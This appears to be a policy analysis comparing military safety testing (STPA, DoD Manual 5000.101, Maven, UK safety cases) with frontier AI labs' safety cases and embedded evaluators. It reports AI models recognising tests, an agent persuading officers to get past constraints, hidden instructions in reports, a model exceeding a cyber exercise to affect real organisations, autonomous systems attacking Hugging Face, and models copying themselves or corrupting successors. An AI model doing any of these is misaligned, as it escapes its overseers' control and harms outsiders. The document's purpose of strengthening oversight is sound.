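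War is harder to imitate than office work. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that models may unavoidably recognize some tests of high-stakes tasks. Developers probably don't use models for many of these tasks yet, so a model that encounters one has good reason to suspect a test. Military exercises give a model further clues, because participants label their messages as exercise traffic so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. Removing the labels might make a test more convincing to the model, but it might also lead a missile crew to act on an exercise order as if it were real.

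### Is this just another adaptive enemy?

Military testers have long planned for opponents who hide, deceive and change tactics. Pilots playing Soviet helicopter crews exposed the Sergeant York gun's short range, and Directive 3000.09 requires tests against adaptive adversaries. One could reasonably expect the armed forces to cope better than most organizations with a system that behaves differently when watched.

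Military testers' experience with adversaries helps less with frontier AI than it first appears to, because a weapon's enemy is outside the weapon. Testers can recruit a team to play the enemy and try to make the weapon fail. Because they know what the enemy is trying to do, they can have some confidence in a weapon that survives a resourceful team. But if an AI system behaves differently in tests than in use, even the most resourceful team learns only how it behaves in tests.

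The way the military handles its own people is a better precedent than weapons testing. Someone can pass a background check and still betray secrets later, so commanders also use surprise inspections and limit what one person can do. Nuclear units don't let anyone work alone on a weapon, even someone who did well in screening. Commanders also plan around what an enemy could do, because they seldom know what it intends. Engineers could similarly assume that an AI agent might send any order its connections allow, and ask what would stop a bad one.

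### Leveson's alternative to looking for broken parts

Nancy Leveson has argued for decades that engineers should analyze safety in roughly this way, though mainly for reasons unrelated to AI. Leveson (2004) accepts that tracing an accident through a chain of failures works well for broken hardware and fairly simple systems, but the method works poorly for accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component worked as specified.

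*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a planned Navy test in which a pilot, as ordered, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Designers had programmed the software to choose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna blocked the dummy, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently, nobody involved had known it could do this.

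No component had broken. The system lacked a constraint, such as a rule that software must never substitute a live missile for a dummy.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. People, software, managers and regulators help keep a system within safe limits, and accidents happen when a limit is missing or nobody enforces it. *Engineering a Safer World* applies this idea to a friendly-fire accident, Leveson's longest worked case. It traces the failures of control from the aircraft through a radar plane's crew to higher command.

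This is a strong argument against the claim that agents make safety engineering obsolete. Leveson and Thomas had already rejected the assumptions that components behave the same way together as alone, that engineers can ignore feedback loops, and that they can study interactions one pair at a time. On this view, agents have worsened a problem that complex software created long ago, and engineers who had stopped relying on those assumptions have fewer assumptions to give up.

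Engineers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident to limit the harm. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting how the ship might sink. They think normal accidents theory is too pessimistic because it considers only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts, which makes a system more complicated. Designers can instead simplify the system or loosen the links between its parts. For example, air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so there is time to correct a mistake before a collision.

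A military agent could have similar slack if its orders took effect only after a delay, or if it could move only a few units at a time. Either limit would slow the agent, and speed is one of the main reasons to buy it.

### STPA in four steps

Leveson's theory underlies a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. To see how STPA works, suppose the commander now lets the allocation agent send orders directly to units.

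**First, analysts define what they want to prevent.** They list losses, which can include anything the people involved consider unacceptable, from deaths to a failed mission. Here, the loss is the death of soldiers in the main force. They then look for hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is that the main force attacks without a screen. Reversing it gives a constraint that the main force must not attack without a screen. A second constraint covers what to do if the first fails, such as detecting that the screen is missing and delaying the attack.

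**Second, they map who controls what.** The commander gives the agent goals, the agent sends orders to units, and the units report back. A duty officer can suspend the agent. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes each controller, human or computer, as having beliefs about the situation and a way of choosing actions based on them. Feedback keeps those beliefs up to date.

**Third, they examine how each order could be dangerous.** *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four ways an action can be unsafe. The examples below apply them to the agent's orders about the screen.

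| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give a necessary order | It fails to replace a screening unit that has suffered heavy losses |
| It gives a dangerous order | It sends the screening unit away just before the attack |
| It gives an order at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence | It releases the unit before a replacement arrives |
| An action lasts too long or ends too soon | It keeps the unit on a temporary task after the attack begins |

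**Fourth, they work out how this could happen.** The commander might bring the attack forward by radio without anyone updating the agent's data. An enemy might hide instructions in a report the agent reads. Or the duty officer might see the danger but need a superior's permission to suspend the agent. Each scenario suggests a requirement. Conventional software could block any order that moves a screening unit until its replacement reports that it is in position, and the duty officer could have authority to act alone.

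None of these steps requires a failure rate, a complete specification or an inspection of the model's weights, and analysts can start before anyone has built the agent.

Leveson and Thomas write that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios the others found and many more, at a lower cost. They developed and promote the method, so evidence from users is more persuasive. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google estimated that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but Google made the estimate in hindsight, and it concerns the reliability of an online service.

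### When nobody knows what the model wants

STPA is useful for a model with uncertain goals because analysts don't have to determine what those goals are. The agent might send the screening unit away because of old data, an enemy's hidden instructions or an aim it acquired in training. Software that blocks the order would protect the main force in all three cases.

The method can also expose dangers that tests of a model would miss. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents inside an imaginary AI company. With STPA, they found that slow procedures or delayed warnings could make an order to shut down an agent come too late, even if staff correctly recognized the need for it. With another of the methods, they found that reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside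 its code may just confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. They worked from public documents, so the dangers they identified are plausible but not confirmed at any company.

Uncertain goals cause more trouble when the model might look for a way around its constraints. Analysts decide what goes on the map of controllers, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw it differently. An agent that can't move the screening unit itself might persuade an officer to move it. Analysts can include this possibility in STPA, but the method doesn't measure how persuasive the agent is or identify other routes they have overlooked. One related method, which studies how ordinary variations in work combine to cause accidents, explicitly assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls.

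Control also depends on honest feedback, and the commander may see only the agent's summaries of the units' reports. An STPA analyst would probably ask for a separate channel from the units to the commander. That channel would help only if officers had time to read the reports, and they may have wanted the agent so that they could avoid that work.

STPA doesn't supply the estimate that MIL-STD-882 requires for risk acceptance, either. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the dangers they found, because they had no data on how often each might occur or how much harm it would do. A program could use STPA to find hazards and then count the independent safeguards against each one, as an appendix to MIL-STD-882E allows for software defects. But two safeguards that fail independently in accidents may not do so when an agent is trying to get past both.

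In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach a similar position from another branch of safety engineering. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave. They consider this infeasible for AI, so they want engineers to trust the AI as little as possible and rely on the system around it instead. In *ML for Safety Engineering*, Dietterich (2025) also adopts Leveson's view of safety as control, but warns that no single validation method is enough.

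How far engineers can follow this advice depends on the model's job. Officers can list many of the orders that an allocation agent must never send, and simple software can recognize them. A model that does weapons research produces designs and code, and a rule can block the dangerous ones only if somebody can tell them apart from the rest.

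## How have defense bodies tested AI systems so far?

The Defense Department has published detailed instructions for testing AI but few test results. Its manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and the agents built on them. For the department's largest AI programs, officials have mostly published user counts rather than error rates.

### Guidance for testers

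The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI, published testing frameworks in 2024 that programs are not required to follow. According to Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, the frameworks add AI-specific detail that the department's general testing rules lack. They advise testers to set performance criteria for systems whose answers vary and to identify the conditions in which a system performs acceptably. The office also recommends measuring how much confidence users should have in a model's outputs, according to Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*. For a drone that identifies trucks, testers might report separate results for snow, dusk and high altitude, each with a margin of error, instead of a single accuracy figure.

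In 2025, the Department of Defense published two guidebooks for engineers who run developmental tests. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* recommends checking early for calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a system only as much as its performance deserves. The guidebook for autonomous systems adds assurance cases and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. The office behind both guidebooks describes the methods and tools for testing AI as "still emerging" on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

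The operational test office, DOT&E, has issued binding procedures. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on December 9, 2024, and covers both operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines whether a system can survive attack and destroy its targets. In July 2026, the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the manual and recorded no changes.

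The manual's most useful rule is that testers must keep a set of examples the developers never see. Developers train a model on one set, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers. The testers' hidden set can't repeat any example from those three, and it should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. Without this rule, developers could tune a model to the test, even unintentionally, and it would pass without being any better in the field.

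The fourth set must also resemble the place where troops will use the model. Testers have to report measures such as precision (the share of a model's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real targets it finds). Suppose a test set contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are enemy trucks. The model flags 120 vehicles, including 90 of the enemy trucks, so its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 90 percent. On a busy road with 100 enemy trucks among 10,000 vehicles, the same model would still find 90 of them, but it would also flag about 330 other vehicles, so its precision would fall to 21 percent. The Patriot's designers had a similar problem in Iraq, where friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

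Testers and program managers have several other duties under the manual:

- They must test the model together with the rest of the system and its users, and find out whether users can predict what it will do and notice when it goes wrong.
- Live-fire testers must attack it, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs.
- Test plans must state when developers retrain the model, and whether they do so during the test itself.
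- The program manager must give testers access to the training data and technical specifications, and must set criteria for testing the system again after troops start using it.

Several of these duties address problems that Richard and colleagues identified in their study of eight testing assumptions. But the manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Companies use both to make frontier models. DOT&E promised to update the manual when procedures for these kinds of AI mature, but 19 months later the official list showed no update. The manual isn't entirely consistent about excluding generative AI, since it requires test plans to account for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

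The exclusion leaves testers without AI-specific procedures for chatbots and agents, though the laws on operational testing still apply to any system they would otherwise cover. The exclusion was defensible in 2024, because a procedure designed for image classifiers could have given misleading assurance about a language model. It is harder to defend now that more than a million people in the department use language models.

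Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports on a newer instruction that covers some of the same topics. Since September 8, 2026, it has required each part of the department to identify the risks of every AI use, check performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring them afterward. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. The rules are sensible, but the organization that wants to use the AI also decides whether its benchmarks are good enough. Congress created DOT&E because it distrusted that arrangement for weapons.

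### What the test office has reported

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has chapters on dozens of programs, from the F-35 fighter to an Army payroll system, but none on Maven or GenAI.mil. The report covers the year to September 2025, and GenAI.mil didn't open until that December. Maven, however, had been in use for years. The military services, the combatant commands or the contractor may still have tested Maven, and some results may be classified.

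The office's evaluations of other systems suggest what independent testers might find. Of the 26 in which it judged the testing itself, it found the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The problems included a lack of operational testing before early fielding, and differences between the version tested and the version troops received. Both are likely to be common with AI models, which companies replace every few months.

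DOT&E had enough evidence to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four of them (36 percent) effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. The drop may be due to chance, since at the old rate a result this low would occur about one year in five. More strikingly, the office didn't have enough data for a full assessment in ten of its 28 system reports.

The office says it will "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy and manuals, so it may still add procedures for generative AI. Outsiders may find the results harder to see. POGO has archived the office's annual reports and lists of programs under oversight because the department made them much less accessible. In August 2026, Terrill reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the department was ending the public reports.

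### Chatbots for everyone

The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to study generative AI. In December 2024 it closed the task force and created the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to put the technology to use. Neither body appears to have published test results for a system that it later fielded.

The clearest public example of a test from this period is a red-teaming pilot by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts used three language models to summarize clinical notes and answer medical questions, and they recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Clinicians were a good choice of testers because they can recognize dangerous answers that a programmer would miss. But judging the failure rate also requires the number of attempts, since 800 problems in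 1,000 attempts would be alarming, while 800 in a million might be acceptable for some uses.

GenAI.mil then gave a far larger group access to commercial models. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 that the platform had over 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 AI agents (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The department had trained more than 30,000 people, or about one for every 40 users. The statement contains no error rates or other test results.

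Stanley told Congress that some of those agents give staff guidance on the law of armed conflict. This use would be fairly easy to test. Military lawyers could write several hundred questions with agreed answers, keep them from the developers, and publish the share that an agent gets right. They could also check whether its answers express uncertainty on questions where the lawyers disagree. The department may have run a similar test internally, but a commander reading the public record cannot tell how much to trust the agent's advice.

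GAO found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office, which should oversee such questions, had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026 (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

### Maven and Agent Network

Maven has a longer record. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Developers have had more than two years since then to improve the algorithms, so these figures don't describe today's system. But they show that the Army can measure Maven's accuracy and that its accuracy depends heavily on conditions.

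Stanley's testimony instead gives evidence of scale and speed. He told Congress that since February 2026, Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. He said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and elsewhere in the statement that they had cut the time to synchronize targeting from weeks to hours. These may be different stages of the work, but he doesn't define either. He concluded that the question "now is not whether it works".

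Success in war is evidence that officers find a system useful, and no test range can fully imitate a war. But that success is weak evidence of accuracy unless someone checks what the strikes hit. If 1 percent of 13,000 targets were mistakes, 130 strikes would have hit the wrong thing, and the total number of strikes would be the same. An operational test would also compare Maven with the older way of working, as DOT&E did with the Apache helicopter.

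All combatant commands now have Maven, and staff are also starting to use it for logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A test of how well it finds tanks would be almost no help in judging how well it forecasts missile stocks. The department is turning Maven into a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget and the formal acquisition system. This could bring more testing, because such programs normally need an approved test strategy. In that testing, the manual's procedures would suit the image-recognition models that find vehicles in drone footage, but not the language models that officers consult about the results.

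Agent Network has the least evidence behind it, partly because it is so new. It is meant to put AI agents into command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The department included the project in its January 2026 AI strategy and promised rigorous testing in a June announcement, but as of early December there is no public sign of a test plan or results. A related project, Ender's Foundry, is a simulation environment that draws on data from live exercises and might eventually provide a place to run tests. Stanley says the department will use it to improve how people and machines work together and to develop new tactics. Testers could use the same simulations to look for dangerous orders if they were assigned to do so.

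### Can a program office find the rules it needs?

Even a conscientious program manager may struggle to work out which guidance applies. Lugo and Davis studied this problem by taking two imaginary programs through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and the other was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. Because both followed the same rules, any extra difficulty with the targeting system would probably come from its use of AI.

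They rated the guidance on five needs as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting system, the results were:

| Need | Guidance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in separate documents that a program might overlook |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum standards for recording where data came from, checking labels or tracking versions |
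| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, weights and software |
| Updates and monitoring | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No fixed review of whether operators can override the system |

The existing rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, but their gaps could have serious consequences in the targeting system. If that system recommended a school as a target, investigators might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software bug, corrupted training data or a tampered model. A program might also treat a retrained model as a routine software update and skip the checks the model needs.

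One of the two researchers made all the ratings, with no second person to check them, and neither examined a real program. They caution that their findings may not apply to simpler uses such as GenAI.mil. An "explicit" rating for testing means only that instructions exist, and an office could ignore them.

The paper's list of governing documents omits Manual 5000.101, which makes the results look somewhat worse than they should. The manual requires programs to track versions of data and models and to set criteria for retesting after fielding. It would partly fill two gaps for a targeting system that uses conventional machine learning, although each program would still choose its own criteria. It would not fill any part of those gaps for a targeting system built on a language model.

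### A proposal for frontier models

Pistillo and Stix's October 2025 proposal covers the models that the manual leaves out. They work with Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, so they are recommending the kind of work their employer does. They start from two principles that the department adopted in 2020, that models should be reliable and governable. A reliable model dependably does what its designers intended and avoids undesirable behavior. People can disengage or deactivate a governable model if it misbehaves.

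To test these qualities, they would check whether a model secretly works against its users, and whether the safeguards around it would hold if it did. They know of no test that can prove a model reliable, only tests that can reveal signs that it isn't, so the safeguards have to work even when a model has passed.

The schedule uses the military's existing stages, but a model could move back and forth between them. Developmental testers would first examine the model in a controlled setting. If it did well enough, operational testers would repeat the tests under realistic conditions, starting with unclassified, low-stakes work such as preparing documents. They would gradually give it more access and more sensitive tasks. If the model behaved in a worrying way, it would return to the developmental testers, who would investigate before operational testing resumed.

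Before testing began, officials would write the acceptable failure rates into the program's master test plan, along with the number of tests and the access testers need. This would keep them from deciding after the fact that a bad result was good enough, as the Army arguably did in its later evaluations of the Sergeant York gun. The acceptable rates would depend on the use and might be zero for some military uses.

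Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 trials without a failure, which would be ruinously expensive for missiles but could take an afternoon for a language model. However, no number of trials can establish a rate of exactly zero, and a model that recognizes the tests could pass all of them. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that researchers can't yet identify a precise threshold for this kind of misconduct. They would use the limits to reject clearly unacceptable models, which is a more modest aim than certifying the rest as safe.

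The proposal also gives officials a way to enforce the limits. The department bought its prototype models through flexible contracts called other transaction agreements. If a prototype meets the success measures in its agreement, the department can award a production contract without restarting the contracting process. Pistillo and Stix would include the failure rates in those measures, so a company whose model failed would lose the larger production contract. Stanley says the department can now award such agreements in as little as 45 days. The proposal needn't slow this down, because testing would happen during the prototype work. The department has given no public sign that it has adopted the idea.

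Testing inside the government matters more for models the public never sees. Outside researchers often find faults in commercial models after release, but they can't examine a version that a company has adapted for classified networks, and the same would be true of a model trained by the state. Stanley told Congress that planned computing centers would let the department train very large models on classified data.

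### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence puts more weight on a written argument. Its safety standard for contractors, Defence Standard 00-56, requires a safety case, which must explain why the evidence shows that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment, not just list the tests it passed. Richard and colleagues found that this kind of reasoning is the weak part of the case for AI agents, so requiring it would at least expose the weakness.

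The ministry also names duty holders, who are personally accountable for risks to life. They come from the chain of command that operates the equipment, whereas under MIL-STD-882 a buying official accepts the risk. A duty holder must stop an activity unless its risks are both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, a limit that MIL-STD-882 does not set.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The review led to Britain's duty holder system. The American guidebook for autonomous systems now recommends assurance cases too, but program managers don't have to use them.

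## Is the military discipline stricter than what AI companies do?

AI companies now write "safety cases" too, a term they borrowed from industries such as defense and nuclear power. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue that the companies have redefined "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming", and so replaced limits on risk that the public had a say in with measures of their own. If this is right, a defense-run effort that adopted company methods would be replacing a stricter discipline with a looser one.

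### Three borrowed terms

To a safety engineer, *safety* means keeping a system from harming people, property or its surroundings in a particular use. AI companies often use the word to mean alignment or limits on a model's capabilities.

Britain's Ministry of Defence uses *safety case* in the traditional sense, but Google DeepMind's safety framework describes a robustness target "set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West object that this reverses the order, because a safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody has already justified.

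In cybersecurity, *red-teaming* means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds. In AI, it now means prompting a model for harmful output and then adjusting its safeguards. Weapons testers would call that stress testing, and they would first ask what the model is meant to do.

The confusion could mislead a buyer. Suppose an officer choosing a targeting tool reads in a company's report that the catastrophic risk from its model is low. The claim may be true and well argued, but it concerns things like a model secretly undermining its developers, not how often the tool will mistake a school for a barracks. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type rather than certifying vehicles in general.

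### How safe is safe enough?

Their standard of comparison comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, moved into commercial nuclear power and helped found the quantitative study of risk. Starr distinguished measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail and how many people it might kill. How much risk people should accept depends on what they value, and Starr thought that in a democracy the engineer's job ends with supplying the estimate. He considered it a sign of an autocratic society when experts also made the decision.

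Starr's proposal for nuclear power left a wide range of possible risk levels, and a country can't calculate where in that range to settle. He suggested an upper bound of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the ordinary risks of living, and a design target of one per 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. If everyone in a country of 340 million were exposed, the upper bound would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the design target three or four.

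Once the limit is settled, engineers can turn it into a requirement for a safeguard. Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate this with safety integrity levels, which grade how dependable a safeguard must be.

| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | How far it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
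| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |

Suppose a chemical tank would burst from pressure once a year without a shutdown system, and the public will accept one burst in 5,000 years. The shutdown system must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it needs level 3 and may fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies. To show that by testing alone, engineers would need about 15,000 trials without a failure. The calculation starts from the accepted rate of one burst in 5,000 years, which engineers can't get from the table.

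Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies never supply that starting number. A company may claim that its models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining a catastrophe.

This criticism is fair, but it also applies to the military. The two researchers cite MIL-STD-882 as defining thresholds for acceptable risk. But its thresholds only determine who must sign off on a risk, and defense officials drew up its risk matrix without a public debate. According to the paper itself, Starr grouped military organizations with autocratic powers because he thought both put the welfare of the regime ahead of the risk to individuals. The paper's main example of limits set by public deliberation is nuclear power, where American regulators mostly oversee privately owned plants.

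### What the older terms leave out

The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that traditional safety engineering assumes a defined use. A company that trains a frontier model doesn't know everything its customers will do with it, and some dangers exist before there are any customers. The model might be able to help someone build a biological weapon, or it might act against its developers while they are still testing it. MIL-STD-882E has no category for either danger. Its software tables classify a program by how much control its intended function gives it over a hazard, which works only if the program does nothing outside that function.

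A test in 2026 shows how that can go wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the network was simulated, an engineer who looked only at the model's assigned job might have put the model in the "no safety impact" category, and the standard would then have required no safety work.

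Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that an ordinary hazard analysis would have prevented the harm. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. An analyst who asked how a simulated attack might reach a real computer would have found the open connection quickly. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests, which is the kind of fix MIL-STD-882 ranks highest. But closing the connection doesn't show why the model went outside its task, or whether it would do so again in a job that needs the internet. Answering those questions requires studying the model, as Anthropic did by going through the transcripts.

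The incident also makes it harder to dismiss dangers from a model's own behavior as "speculative", which the two researchers did in 2025. Their definition of safety already allows for such dangers, since it includes harm caused by the system's intent. Starr's work allows for them too. He distinguished individual risk, now usually measured as one person's yearly chance of death, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. If a technology had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be only a hundredth of Starr's upper bound for nuclear power, yet few people would call it acceptable. Extinction is an extreme societal risk, so a democracy that weighed both kinds of risk, as Starr thought democracies do, would have to consider it.

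Engineers can apply the older measures to alignment once someone defines what counts as a failure. If the institute had relied on Mythos 5 itself to stay within the exercise, the model would have failed in 21 percent of runs, which is too often even for safety integrity level 1. That figure comes from one kind of test with the safeguards off, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use.

Companies have moved somewhat closer to the traditional form since 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims, several of them divided into smaller ones. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Critics can dispute each claim separately. However, the main claims still use words like "low" and "somewhat unlikely" where Starr would have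 wanted a number.

### Who sets the limit, and who signs?

AI companies set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report. New evidence can justify a new threshold, but the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and reports whether its models have crossed it.

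METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has already questioned one such announcement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

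A military program manager can't change the risk matrix alone or choose who accepts a risk. The military is therefore stricter about procedure, but neither it nor the AI companies have a publicly agreed limit on risk.

An AI company can name an executive to sign for a risk, but the company chooses that executive, and nobody signs on behalf of the public. The military's user representative speaks for the troops who use a weapon, so the role would be only a partial model for frontier AI. It's unclear who would represent the public if a government laboratory trained a model that endangered people in general.

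### Who tests, and with what right?

Outside testing of AI companies changed quickly in the fall of 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work under the new arrangement. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

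The table gives their main terms. The terms for Anthropic come from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Those for OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and statements collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

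| Evaluator | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, offices and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require redactions in preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
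| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

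Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further complaints, including that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen and their work is valuable, but that the program falls short of what Altman promised.

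The operational test office is in a much stronger position than an AI company's evaluators because its powers come from law. A program can't pick a friendlier director or cancel the office's oversight. An AI company's evaluators have only the powers the company has agreed to give them.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. These are good reasons not to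 treat METR as a regulator, but METR has still criticized Anthropic in public.

The companies and their evaluators are well ahead of the military in knowing what to look for. Apollo will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will read models' raw chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering. The test office's AI manual has no equivalent procedures because it excludes generative AI.

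Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model comes too late for some of the worst dangers. A misaligned model that only the developer's staff are using might already set up an unauthorized copy of itself or corrupt the training of its successor. The military's strongest legal check, the operational test just before full-rate production, has the same weakness. A government laboratory might use a model for months to do research and write code without planning to field it, and the law would not require an operational test.

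### What the public gets to read

A company's evaluator can publish harsh criticism if the company allows it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the eight-claim argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms older than the October arrangement. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it redacted nothing.

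Two weeks later METR had much more access but could show readers less of what it found. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the preset categories it had announced in October. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence removed, but readers can't check that evidence themselves.

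In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary procedure for investigating and disclosing bad behavior by the company's models. It came with six reports on incidents from the previous six months.

The military's advantage in disclosure is that Congress receives the test director's reports on major weapons unedited. The public gets less, and the department is reportedly ending the public versions. The public can currently learn more about how frontier models misbehave from the companies than from the department, but the companies could stop publishing wherever no law requires it.

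### Who can stop a release?

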